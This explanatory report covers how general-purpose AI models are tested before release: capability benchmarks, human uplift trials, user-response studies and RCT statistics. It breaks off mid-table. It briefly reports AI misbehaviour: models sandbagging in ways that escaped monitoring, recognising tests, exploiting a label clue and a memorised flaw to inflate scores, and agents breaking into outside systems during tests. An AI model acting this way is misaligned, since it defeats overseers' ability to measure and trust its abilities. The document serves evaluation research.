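# How human-uplift and user-response studies inform the testing of general-purpose AI before release

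## What is tested before a general-purpose AI model is released?

A general-purpose AI model is one that can do many different tasks and that companies build into many products. The best-known examples are the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Before releasing a new model, its developer tests it to decide whether to release it, to whom, and with which safeguards. This testing is usually called pre-deployment evaluation. In some tests, evaluators give the model problems and score its answers. Others need human participants because they measure what people manage to do with the model or how using it affects them.

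The literature also uses the terms "frontier AI" and "foundation models". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines for studies with human participants, treats these as names for roughly the same class of system.

### Why an open range of uses makes testing hard

Researchers can't specify a test for a chatbot as they would a trial of a blood pressure drug, which has a dose, a kind of patient and an outcome to measure. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to developers deliberately leaving open what such systems are for. Evaluators therefore struggle to say what a test should measure, and have often settled for vague targets such as "general intelligence". The same input can also produce different outputs, so one good answer is weak evidence about the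 next. And people may talk with these systems for months, so some effects on users may build up too slowly to show up in any single exchange.

Medicine differs only in degree. Doctors also prescribe drugs for unplanned uses, and some side effects are discovered only after launch. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues give the example of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, which a US database of incident reports helped to uncover and which led to a changed dosage recommendation for males aged 12 to 17. But unplanned use is normal for a chatbot, and the same person may ask it about a rash, a rental contract and a spreadsheet formula in one evening.

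Evaluators therefore have to choose which risks to test for. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests the most advanced models, lists its priorities in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*: misuse in chemistry, biology and hacking; effects on individuals and society; models that act on their own; and the strength of safeguards. It acknowledges that the range of applications makes it difficult to anticipate every risk.

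### The weeks before a release

Testing starts before training ends. Anthropic tested several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 (copies saved at different points in training), as well as the release candidate, the near-final version it planned to ship. Some of the snapshots were "helpful-only", meaning they lacked the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Evaluators want such versions because they can't tell from a refusal whether the model could have done the task, and users may later find a way around the safeguards. For example, Anthropic used a helpful-only variant of Claude Opus 5.5 to test how well the model could plan and run a simulated covert influence operation (*System Card*, 2026).

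Outside organisations often test the model during the same weeks. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), three of them examined the model behind Claude Mythos 5.2 before release: the AI Security Institute, Frontier Design, and METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own. They may test a different version from the one the public gets. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, from the newsletter thezvi, notes that METR had an early version, which was stronger at AI research than the model Anthropic released.

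Access also depends largely on the developer's consent. Anthropic declined to let the AI Security Institute test the previous model, Mythos 5.1, before release, as Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, citing the Financial Times. In the United States, an executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for voluntary government access of up to 30 days, while a bill introduced in November would make reviews compulsory, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

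How much testing can be done before release depends on the method. The AI Security Institute describes three tiers of testing, which it calls a work in progress. Automated tests run within a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. Worrying results lead to another one to two weeks of manual work, including some red teaming, in which specialists probe the model for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. The most thorough tier takes several weeks and can include studies with human participants.

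The developer then decides whether to release the model, to whom and with what safeguards, weighing the test results against any capability thresholds it has set itself and any legal duties. Outsiders usually learn what the tests found from the system card, a technical report on how the developer built and tested the model. Anthropic made an early version of Claude Mythos Preview available to its own staff on 24 February 2026 and published the model's *System Card* (2026) on 7 April. Because of the model's hacking ability, only selected partners got access, for defensive security work. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in two versions. The general public gets Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with stricter safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and organisations that pass a verification programme can apply for the less restricted version.

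### Four kinds of test

| Kind of test | Question it answers | Who takes part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability test | What can the model do by itself? | Nobody; evaluators score the model's output |
| Human uplift study | How much better do people perform a task with the model than without it? | Participants with access and participants without |
| User-response study | How do the model's outputs change people's decisions, beliefs, feelings or habits? | Participants who read its answers or talk with it |
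| Operational trial | What happens when real users do real or realistic work with it? | A limited number of users, under observation |

Suppose a developer expects many people to ask its new model for health advice. For a capability test, evaluators might write 300 patient descriptions, have doctors agree on the right advice for each (call an ambulance, see a doctor this week, stay at home), and count how often the model's advice matches. They can rerun the test overnight for each new version. But a real user with chest pain may leave out an important symptom that the trained person writing the test descriptions would include.

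In a human uplift study, members of the public receive the same cases in everyday language and decide what they would do. Half of them can consult the model, and the other half use whatever they would normally use, such as a search engine. The result is the difference in the share of right decisions between the groups. It could be small even if the model alone scores 95%, because participants may describe the case badly, or receive the right advice among several suggestions and follow a different one.

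In a user-response study, researchers might follow people who bring their own worries to the model for a month, to see whether they become more anxious, put off seeing a doctor, believe something false that the model told them, or check in ten times a day. Counting the model's correct answers would not measure any of these effects. Anthropic made a related point in a paper of 13 November 2026, which Kumari describes in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A model that refuses every question about suicide can score well on a test of refusal rates, yet a person with suicidal thoughts may need an empathetic reply and guidance towards human help.

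In an operational trial, a clinic might let 200 of its patients write to the model while a nurse reads along and can step in. The trial could reveal problems that nobody had thought to test for, such as patients who mix two languages or send photographs of laboratory results, or a nurse who stops checking after a quiet week.

The four kinds of test support one another. The AI Security Institute uses human uplift studies to learn what level of model ability should cause concern, then tracks that level with cheaper automated tests. It warns against basing strong claims on automated tests alone, because they do not reflect how people use a model.

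### Uplift and response

Uplift is the improvement in what a person can do with a model's help, while user response is how the interaction affects the person. One conversation can produce both. For example, a patient may make a better decision with the model's help but come away more frightened, or less willing to decide alone next time. Developers hope for uplift on some tasks, such as patients judging their symptoms, and fear it on others, such as those that resemble building a weapon.

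The distinction between measuring performance and measuring response is less clear for decisions. Researchers measure performance when they score a decision against a right answer, and response when they record how advice shifted someone's choice, regardless of direction. Studies of advice often do both.

The word "uplift" causes confusion because organizations use it differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* documents conflicting uses: the research institute RAND uses it for any gain in human performance from access to AI, the AI Security Institute ties it to bad actors and harmful tasks, and OpenAI has applied it to differences between versions of a model. Scale AI uses it in yet another way for its 600-question chemistry benchmark. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the company's research lead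 describes the aim as finding out how much uplift a novice can get from a language model. No novice takes part in answering the questions, so the benchmark is a capability test. Its scores may well be a useful hint about uplift, but somebody would have to check that novices get better results with models that score higher.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes that developers publish three separate scores for the same task: one for people alone, one for the model alone, and one for people with the model.

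### Randomized trials, control arms and threat models

A randomized controlled trial (RCT) measures uplift by assigning participants by chance to groups with or without access to the model. With enough participants, the groups resemble each other in everything except that access, so researchers can attribute a difference in outcome to the model. Comparing patients who already use a chatbot with patients who don't would be a poor way to measure uplift, because the users may be younger, healthier or better at looking things up, and any of these could explain why they do better.

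The control arm is the group that works without the model under test, usually with internet access. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the standard design for misuse studies. Participants work on tasks such as drafting an attack plan, some with a language model and the internet and others with the internet only, and experts rate the results for accuracy and completeness. Both arms have the internet because the release decision depends on what the model adds to what anyone can already find. The arms are hard to keep separate because control participants may secretly use a chatbot. The developer may also update the model partway through, so the 2026 guidelines recommend fixing the version for the length of the study.

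Researchers need a threat model to decide whom to recruit and what task to set, because random assignment does not settle either choice. A threat model states who might cause harm, by what route, and where AI could help them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives an example in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), its report on how developers test for severe risks. If experts believe that a lack of hands-on laboratory skill stops novices from making biological weapons, the assessment should measure whether the model enables novices to carry out laboratory procedures. A high score on written biology questions would not show this. Because the real task would be dangerous, evaluators substitute a harmless one that needs the same skills, and they should give some evidence that the substitute is a good one.

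Accidental harm can be described in the same way, though nobody intends it. For example, a parent asks a model about a child's fever but doesn't mention the child's stiff neck. The model reassures the parent, who waits until morning to get help. Researchers who have written out this scenario know to recruit parents rather than medical students for their study.

### The case for looking past the model's output

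Much of the argument for testing with people goes back to *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, by Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023). They borrowed from safety engineering the idea that harm in a complex system often comes from how its parts interact, so checking each part alone will miss it. They proposed three layers of evaluation. The capability layer covers the model and its technical components, the human interaction layer covers the people who use it, and the systemic impact layer covers society, the economy and the natural environment.

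The paper's main example is misinformation. A test at the capability layer can show how often a model produces false statements. Whether people believe them depends on the reader, the setting, and whether the product labels the text as machine-made, so measuring belief requires a study of people. Any damage to public knowledge then depends on factors such as fact-checking institutions and sharing habits. The paper calls capability evaluation "critical, but insufficient", and it does not rank the layers or require evaluators to take them in order.

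Human uplift studies and user-response studies both belong to the human interaction layer. Operational trials mostly belong there too, though a trial in a clinic can also show some effects on the clinic as a whole. The widest effects may appear only after release, so until then evaluators rely on forecasts and the record of comparable technologies.

In October 2023, the DeepMind team collected the safety evaluations it knew of, and most were at the capability layer. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues cite a similar finding that, by December 2023, fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations considered how people interact with the system.

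This position has since gained supporters. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Reality Check*, argue that standard benchmarks measure immediate output and that longer-term effects call for field testing with people. *CIRCLE* (2026) finds that evaluation still centres on outputs in isolation. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) reports 28 deployments, in fields including healthcare and education, where strong benchmark performance did not lead to practical usefulness. These papers largely argue for a change of method, and 28 cases can show that this gap occurs but not how common it is.

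In its November paper, Anthropic recommends judging whole conversations instead of single replies, with a second AI model playing the user. This improves on one-question tests, but a simulated user can't show how a model affects a person's health or habits. Some misuse testing does involve people. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had experts work with the model on two demanding scientific scenarios, with 16 participants in each. There is also a newer reason to want evidence from outside the laboratory. Help Net Security reports that the 5.2 models voiced suspicion of being evaluated more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

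Human studies are limited partly by how long they take. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (2025) observes that they bring ethical and logistical demands and mostly move more slowly than AI development. Six weeks passed between the first internal use of Claude Mythos Preview and the publication of its system card. A study of whether people grow dependent on a model over several months could not finish in that time, so a developer who wanted such evidence by release day would have to rely on a study of an earlier model.

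## What can tests of the model alone show?

Tests of the model alone fit much more easily into the weeks before a release than studies with participants do. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. It ran four knowledge tests, gave the model a series of computer-based biology tasks and had three of its scientists question it at length. Capability tests can show that a model lacks a skill, and sometimes that it has one. They are less reliable for predicting what people will manage with the model's help, especially now that models outscore experts on many of the tests.

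### How a capability test works

Evaluators need a fixed set of tasks, a scoring rule, a human score for comparison and a plan for getting the model's best performance. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions on practical laboratory problems, such as isolating a virus or working out why an experiment failed. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, which cover methods that could serve either legitimate or harmful research and leave out openly hazardous material.

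Each question describes a laboratory scenario, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. A model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one, which keeps scores low. A test-taker who judges each statement correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors, would get a six-statement question fully right only 26% of the time (0.8⁶). At 90% per statement, that would rise to 53%. A modest improvement in judging individual statements can therefore double the score.

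For comparison, 36 virologists took the test and averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a bar of 31%, roughly the 80th-percentile score in that group.

Expert baselines can be unreliable. For another troubleshooting test, OpenAI recruited only 12 scientists, so their 80th-percentile score depends on the few best. SecureBio often gives each expert only part of a test, and the one expert who beat GPT-5.5 on SecureBio's test of rare biological knowledge had answered only two questions. The Frontier Model Forum notes that experts' results may also depend on how much time they get, whether they can look things up, and what they earn for doing well.

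Elicitation is the effort and skill evaluators put into getting a model to show its full ability. They may let it reason for longer, give it search and programming tools, or use a version without refusal training. They must also decide how to score any remaining refusals. OpenAI counts them as correct answers to get a cautious upper estimate, while SecureBio leaves them out of its corrected scores. This choice can determine whether a model scores above or below experts. On a 60-question test of hands-on laboratory know-how, where the expert score was 80%, GPT-6 Astra scored 63% with refusals counted as wrong and 90% with them counted as right.

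### Questions, long tasks and expert probing

A question benchmark shows whether the model knows something and can apply it to a problem that someone else has described well. It also gives a precise score. SecureBio ran the virology test at least ten times on GPT-5.5 and reported 52.0%, plus or minus 0.3 points. That margin measures only chance variation between runs, not how well the 322 questions represent what virologists do.

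Long agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools such as a web browser and a programming environment, come closer to real work. In one SecureBio test, the agent must rebuild published biological AI tools from the scientific papers that describe them. A version of Astra without refusal training reached 83% of the original tools' performance, compared with 69% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same six tasks.

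Some agent tasks closely resemble the harmful act itself. OpenAI told Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser, and barred the supervising experts from contributing ideas. Astra had a working attack after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the test copy lacked some of the real product's protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. A success like this is direct evidence of a dangerous ability because an attacker would need little more than the model and the right tools. A model cannot complete an equivalent biology task at a computer because somebody has to do the laboratory work.

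Expert red teaming can reveal model behavior that prewritten questions don't cover. Three SecureBio scientists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours with two versions of GPT-5.5. The model usually discussed concepts and withheld practical detail, so they thought it would do little for novices but might help experienced researchers. Innocent-sounding framing sometimes weakened its refusals. When one scientist asked for experiments to follow up a piece of research, the model proposed a series that largely matched a study that had not yet been published.

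These are the judgements of three people, and refusals hindered two of them in their own specialities. A session like this can establish that a model can do something, but 22 hours of conversation can't show how often it would do so for the public.

### The rule-out argument

For several years, developers mainly used capability tests to argue that a model was not dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. For example, if experts agree that novices fail to grow a virus because they can't work out why their cell cultures die, evaluators can test the model on written cases of this problem. If the model does much worse than virologists, it probably can't give a novice the help that a virologist could. The argument is stronger if the model falls short on every skill that the project requires.

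A model's failure on a test can be informative even if the test is unrealistic. A written case is easier than a real one because its author has already picked out the relevant facts, so a model that fails the written case would probably fail the real one too. That is why a few hundred exam questions could matter so much in a release decision.

The argument rests on assumptions, several of which the Frontier Model Forum spells out. One is that risk becomes unacceptable only when the model's help approaches expert level. Another is that the experts have identified the right obstacles. A model that is poor at inventing new biological threats might still help in some way that nobody tested. Users may also combine two models with different strengths. And a user may check an answer against a textbook or notice that it makes no sense, so the user and model together may do better than the model alone.

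### How the argument broke down

Tests of a model alone can show that it is safe only while it scores below experts. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of virologists on Virology Capabilities Test questions in their own specialities. The same year, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out a worrying degree of uplift from the model, though it had not shown that the model was dangerous.

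Scores have since risen further. GPT-5.5 outscored every expert who had taken the virology test. GPT-5.6 Sol outscored every expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests, according to the organisation's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

| Who took the Virology Capabilities Test | Who reported the score | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 36 virologists, on average | SecureBio | 22.1% |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 52.0% |
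| GPT-5.6 Sol, mid-2026 | SecureBio | about 54% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI | 55.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | SecureBio | 57.8% |

OpenAI used four tests to judge whether Astra could help novices with biological weapons. With refusals counted as correct, Astra passed the expert bar on three of them. The fourth was a set of 108 questions about errors in published laboratory procedures, where the bar was 54% and Astra scored 41%, or 45% with refusals counted as correct. Strictly, one missing skill could be enough to rule out the risk if a weapons project can't succeed without it. OpenAI still treated Astra as having reached its "High" level, which calls for stronger safeguards.

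That seems sensible, because failing the test doesn't clearly show that Astra lacks a skill. Astra passed a similar test on unpublished procedures, where the expert bar was only 36%. It would be odd if a model could troubleshoot obscure procedures but not well-known ones. The difference in results may have more to do with the questions, the grading or the two groups of experts than with any problem a novice would face.

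Developers can still use tests of the model alone to rule out risks in two cases. The first is when they can show that a model is weaker than one already on the market and the safeguards are comparable. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic described Claude Sonnet 5 as no advance on its more capable models. The second is when the capability threshold is more demanding. In September, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but concluded, with some uncertainty, that it could not yet replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

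OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about Astra from four prediction tasks, such as forecasting how changes to a protein affect its function. Astra did not meet the threshold on any of them. But tasks like these have no obvious expert score to use as a threshold, and OpenAI acknowledged that three of the four were difficult to set. It based those three partly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Ruling out a capability at this level therefore depends much more on opinion than the older comparison with practising virologists did.

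### Why a high score does not prove that people will succeed

A model may need to answer well to give a novice useful help, but passing the test doesn't show that it can help one.

On the virology test, the model receives an expert's description of an experiment and a list of statements, some of which are true. A novice whose cell culture has died has neither. When describing the problem to the model, they may leave out an important detail, such as the temperature of the incubator, as the patient with chest pain did. They may also have to choose among several explanations, then carry out the repair by hand and recognise whether it worked. The written test covers only the model's answer, which comes between the novice's description and these later steps. In at least one laboratory trial, results have diverged from benchmark scores.

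An answer that earns full marks may still be of little practical use. In one SecureBio task, the agent must design genetic sequences that evade screening by companies that make DNA to order. Astra produced the first answer to earn full marks on both scoring criteria, but SecureBio's experts had doubts about its efficiency and reliability and could not say whether it would work in practice.

In early 2025, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy offered funding to address part of this problem. It wanted tests that could rule risks in, meaning that a strong score would be compelling evidence of an ability to cause serious harm. The tasks had to take world-class experts days or more and require the model to work out the steps itself. Such tests show more about what an agent can do alone, and OpenAI's browser exercise is a good example. They would still not show how a nervous, distracted or badly informed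 person uses the model's advice. OpenAI accepts this limit for biology and says that further laboratory studies with people could change its "High" rating for Astra.

### What the tests are good for, and where they fail

Capability tests are quick to rerun, and evaluators can use them to compare models released months apart because the questions and scoring stay the same. The tests also involve no human participants who could be misled, frightened or taught something dangerous, although AI agents have broken into outside systems during tests.

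A test can become much less useful for release decisions well before it is saturated, which is when scores are so high that it no longer distinguishes one model from the next. The virology test is still some way from saturation, with the best scores under 60%. But it can no longer support a rule-out, because models passed the expert level long ago, and nobody knows whether a rise from 52% to 58% makes any difference to a novice.

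OpenAI has retired two hacking tests because of saturation and is considering retiring two of its four tests of laboratory skill. Astra scored 100% on another hacking benchmark even at its lowest reasoning setting, but OpenAI suspects that memory inflated the result. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published flaw, and used that instead.

Tests may also contain unintended clues. In one protein test, the model had to find which of five candidates would bind to a target, but was not told how many did. Some interim versions of Astra inferred that only one did from a label in the test software that included the words "single_true". A score obtained with such clues partly reflects the model's skill at finding them, which makes it a weaker measure of the model's ability in biology.

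A narrow or artificial task can make a result hard to interpret even when the scoring is sound. Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run an influence campaign, and the score fell in the range that Anthropic's policy associates with harmful manipulation. But the targets were simulated and the test appeared saturated, and Anthropic called the result inconclusive.

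Low scores are also ambiguous, because the evaluators may not have got the best out of the model. GPT-5.5 reasoned well on SecureBio's laboratory-design tasks but sometimes lost marks through trivial mistakes, such as wrong indentation in a program, which a user with a little programming experience could correct in seconds. Removing refusal training doesn't reliably raise scores either, since Astra's ordinary version scored higher on one of the protein tasks than the version without refusal training. People also find better prompts and build better tools after a release. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends leaving a safety margin or treating test results as valid for a limited time.

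### Models that recognise a test

Models other than Claude 5.2 also voice suspicion that they are being tested. Evaluators look for these remarks in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Apollo Research, an outside organisation, tested Astra for deception and sabotage. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra voiced awareness of the test in about half of the samples. Apollo had only three days, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model in either direction.

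Counting a model's remarks about being tested probably misses some cases where it recognizes a test. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's finding that this model could often tell tests from real use even when it did not say so.

A model's ability to recognise that it is being tested matters most for tests of behaviour, such as whether it deceives its users. Tests of knowledge are less affected, because a model can't answer a hard virology question correctly just by recognising the test. But it could answer badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI found that Astra could do this when told to, in ways that escaped monitoring designed to catch it. This doesn't show that Astra tends to sandbag, and Anthropic's monitoring found no sandbagging by Mythos 5.1.

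Sandbagging could only make a model look less capable than it is, so it is no reason to doubt the high virology scores. But it could produce a misleadingly low score, and developers still rely on low scores on tests of more advanced skills to rule out risks.

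## How is a human uplift study designed?

The hard decisions in designing an uplift study are what task to set, whom to recruit, what to give the control group and how many people to include. A poor choice on any of them can produce a precise result that doesn't answer the developer's question.

One recent trial is a good example because its researchers published their methods in detail. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work on five biology tasks. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

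### From the threat model to a task

The threat model was a novice who learns, without a human teacher, the skills needed to make a virus from its known genetic sequence. Staff therefore gave participants safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions. Participants had to find a method themselves and choose the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones.

The tasks were harmless. Participants practised pipetting, grew human cells, assembled DNA, produced a virus that doesn't cause disease and measured RNA. The researchers kept the tasks separate, and nobody had to buy materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps together. This made the trial safer but less like a real project. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies, and one of them warned about this kind of narrowing.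 Researchers have to restrict the routes to harm to be able to study anything, but finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule out uplift on the others.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, which proposes separate scores for people, model and both together, also suggests a way to check whether a harmless task is a good substitute for a dangerous one. Experts would rate tasks on features such as complexity, required expertise and duration, and turn the ratings into a similarity score. Researchers would then test whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on similar ones. But they can't measure uplift on the most dangerous tasks, so they would have to assume that a pattern found among safer tasks still holds. The paper's appendix recommends a minimum correlation of only 0.25, which means results on the substitute would account for about 6% of the variation in results on the real task.

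Tasks also shouldn't be so hard that almost everyone in both arms fails, because the study would then have little chance of showing a difference between them. Hong and colleagues added an easier milestone to each task, such as one successful round of cell growth instead of three, so they could see partial progress.

### Participants and controls

Researchers can't recruit real attackers, so they use students, professionals or other stand-ins. Active Site accepted adults with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main laboratory methods. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, so they probably knew more of the vocabulary than the average person. Cost also restricts the choice. One of Paskov's interviewees studied law students because practising lawyers were too expensive. Recruitment is easier for studies of accidental harm, because researchers can ask actual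 parents or patients to take part.

What "uplift" means in a study depends on what the control group can use. Controls usually have only the internet, so the study estimates what AI adds to ordinary search. If controls have an older AI model, the study estimates what the new release adds to a tool that people already use. Researchers can also give controls access to a human expert, to see whether the model is as useful as a knowledgeable colleague.

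An internet-only control is becoming less realistic, since search engines now show AI answers above their results. Active Site blocked those answers, along with email and messaging, and let participants read online forums but not post questions. An older-AI control is more realistic but can hide a gradual rise in the success rate. If each new release raises the rate by a fifth over the one before, no single step looks alarming, but five of them multiply it by about 2.5. One interviewee called this a "boiling frog" problem. A developer that can afford a third arm could compare the new model with both controls.

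Some studies use the same people in both conditions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had ten participants without science backgrounds alternate between working with and without AI from one task to the next. This design needs fewer people and prevents differences in ability between the conditions. But ten people provide weak evidence about novices in general, however many questions they answer. Participants may also learn something from the model in one task and use it in the next, when they are supposed to be working without it.

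### Running the trial

Researchers normally need to keep the model the same throughout a study. But Zhang and colleagues added a new model halfway through theirs to imitate real-world conditions, and Active Site gave participants new models as companies released them. Active Site's trial therefore estimates the effect of having the leading models of summer 2025, while a developer deciding on a release usually wants to know the effect of one model. Active Site also used models without the safety classifiers that can block dangerous requests. This suits a study of what the models can do for people, but a study of the finished product would leave the classifiers on.

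All participants had four hours of training in using language models before being randomly assigned to groups. If only the AI group had been trained, researchers could not have separated the effect of the training from the effect of the model.

Paskov and colleagues point out that stronger financial incentives make participants' motivation more realistic but also tempt controls to cheat by using AI. Active Site paid by the hour and added a bonus for completing the study. Zhang and colleagues paid most of the people doing their written tasks by the hour, with no reward for good answers. This gave controls little reason to cheat, but real users often care a great deal about succeeding.

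Participants know whether they have a chatbot, but this can be hidden from the people who grade their work. In the Active Site trial, participants labelled their samples with a secret code. Two couriers, who had no role in the assessment, collected the samples and mixed those from different arms together before anyone measured them. It is harder to hide which arm written work came from. Zhang and colleagues found that answers from the AI arm were about 38 words longer on average and more often contained step-by-step lists, so a grader might guess their source.

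### Fixing the analysis in advance

Pre-registration means filing a dated plan before collecting data. The plan states the hypothesis, the main outcome, the sample size and the analysis. Without one, researchers can test many outcomes and emphasise whichever looks best. If a model has no effect and researchers test five independent outcomes at the usual 5% significance level, they have a 23% chance of at least one false positive.

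Hong and colleagues registered one main outcome, completing the three central tasks of cell growth, DNA assembly and virus production, but they still had to change some details. They relaxed the pipetting requirement on the second day because few people were passing. After the trial they lowered the threshold for virus production, and they replaced the planned statistical test because so few participants had succeeded. They made these changes before learning who was in which arm, and they reported them, so readers can judge whether the changes were reasonable.

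A public plan for a misuse study could reveal sensitive methods. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* therefore proposes that government AI institutes run a secure register with independent reviewers.

The main analysis should keep all participants in the group they were randomly assigned to, including those who drop out or barely use the model. If a chatbot frustrated weaker participants into leaving and researchers excluded them, the AI group would have a larger share of stronger participants, and the model would look more helpful than it was. The main analysis of the Active Site trial included the 25 of 153 participants who left early or missed too many sessions.

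### Difference or ratio?

Researchers can express uplift as a difference in success rates or as a risk ratio, which is the rate with AI divided by the rate without it. The two can give very different impressions:

| Task | Success without AI | Success with AI | Difference | Risk ratio | Extra successes per 1,000 people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard task | 1% | 5% | 4 points | 5 | 40 |
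| Easier task | 40% | 60% | 20 points | 1.5 | 200 |

A headline could accurately report that AI makes people five times as likely to succeed at the hard task, even though 95% of people using it still fail. AI increases the success rate on the easier task by a much smaller ratio but produces five times as many extra successes. Which result is more worrying depends on how many people would try each task and how much damage each success would do.

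*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* prefers the ratio of the AI arm's success rate to the control arm's because it has no units and so seems comparable across tasks. It suggests a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect worth worrying about. But that ratio is impossible if more than 20% of controls succeed, because the AI arm's success rate can't exceed 100%. If no control succeeds, the ratio is infinite, which the paper treats as a sign that the model has given people a new ability. In a small study, this could easily happen by chance. If 5% of people can do the task unaided, all 20 people in a control group will fail 36% of the time.

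Some studies report an odds ratio instead. Odds compare successes with failures, so a 5% success rate means odds of 5 to 95. An odds ratio is always further from 1 than the matching risk ratio, so readers who mistake it for a risk ratio will overestimate the effect. Zhang and colleagues report that participants with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, and that accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. Those percentages give a risk ratio of roughly 3.4 and an odds ratio of roughly 3.9. They label their confidence interval as an odds ratio interval, so the 4.16 is probably an odds ratio too. Publishing both success rates next to any ratio would prevent this confusion.

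### How many participants?

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. A common formula for the number of people needed in each arm is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the expected success rate without AI and p₂ is the expected rate with it. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm when the model has no effect, and the 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. The square brackets contain the chance variation in the two arms.

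Suppose researchers expect a rise from 5% to 20%. The first part of the formula is 2.8², or 7.84. The variation is 0.0475 + 0.16 = 0.2075, and the squared difference is 0.15² = 0.0225. The result is 7.84 × 0.2075 / 0.0225, which rounds up to 73 people per arm. For a rise from 5% to 10%, which is a third as large, the formula gives 432 people per arm, almost six times as many.

These calculations depend on guesses about success rates. Hong and colleagues expected AI to raise completion of the three central tasks from 18.8% to 40.4%. For a one-sided test, which looks only for improvement, with 90% power, they calculated that they needed about 75 people per arm. Subject experts and experienced forecasters in a companion survey predicted 12.0% without AI and 27.0% with it, which would require about 115 per arm. In the trial, only 6.6% of controls completed the tasks. At that rate, the trial had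 roughly a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilot studies to get better estimates.

The studies in Paskov's interviews ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. On a pass-or-fail task, a study of 110 people split into two equal arms has 80% power to detect a rise in the pass rate from 5% to about 23%, or from 50% to 75%. Many uplift studies are probably too small to detect more modest effects on such tasks.

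### What a non-significant result leaves open

Suppose 4 of 75 people in the control arm succeed, compared with 7 of 75 people with AI. The difference is 4 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to +12 points. The result isn't statistically significant because the interval includes zero. But the interval also includes a rise of 12 points, which would more than triple the control arm's success rate, so it would be wrong to state in a press release that the model "provides no uplift."

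For a release decision, the upper end of the interval is often the most useful number. If the true rise were more than 12 points, a study of this size would produce a result this low less than about 2.5% of the time. This study could somewhat reassure a developer that worries only about rises of 15 points or more, but not one that worries about a rise of 5 points. Active Site's main result had a risk ratio of 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent both with a model that more than doubled people's chances of success and with one that cut them sharply.

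To claim that uplift is small, researchers should choose the largest acceptable rise beforehand and check that the whole confidence interval stays below it. This is part of an equivalence test. If 5% of people succeed in both arms and the model adds nothing, researchers need about 300 people per arm for an 80% chance that the interval's upper end falls below 5 percentage points. The bound applies only to the model, people, task and hours in the study.

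### How AI puts validity under strain

Paskov and colleagues approached 53 practitioners and interviewed 16 of them in July and August 2025. The interviewees discussed 16 studies. Nine were published, and three are not expected to be, for commercial or security reasons. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, so the paper contains little information about how developers run their own studies. RAND circulated an earlier version in March 2026 as *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, and the May version adds a rating of how specific each problem is to language models.

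The interviews yielded nine challenges and nine proposed solutions. Paskov and colleagues sort the challenges by three kinds of validity. Construct validity is how well the treatment, tasks and measures represent what researchers intend. Internal validity is whether access to the model caused the difference within the study. External validity is whether the result holds for other people, settings and times.

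| Challenge | Validity at risk | Specific to language models? | A proposed solution |
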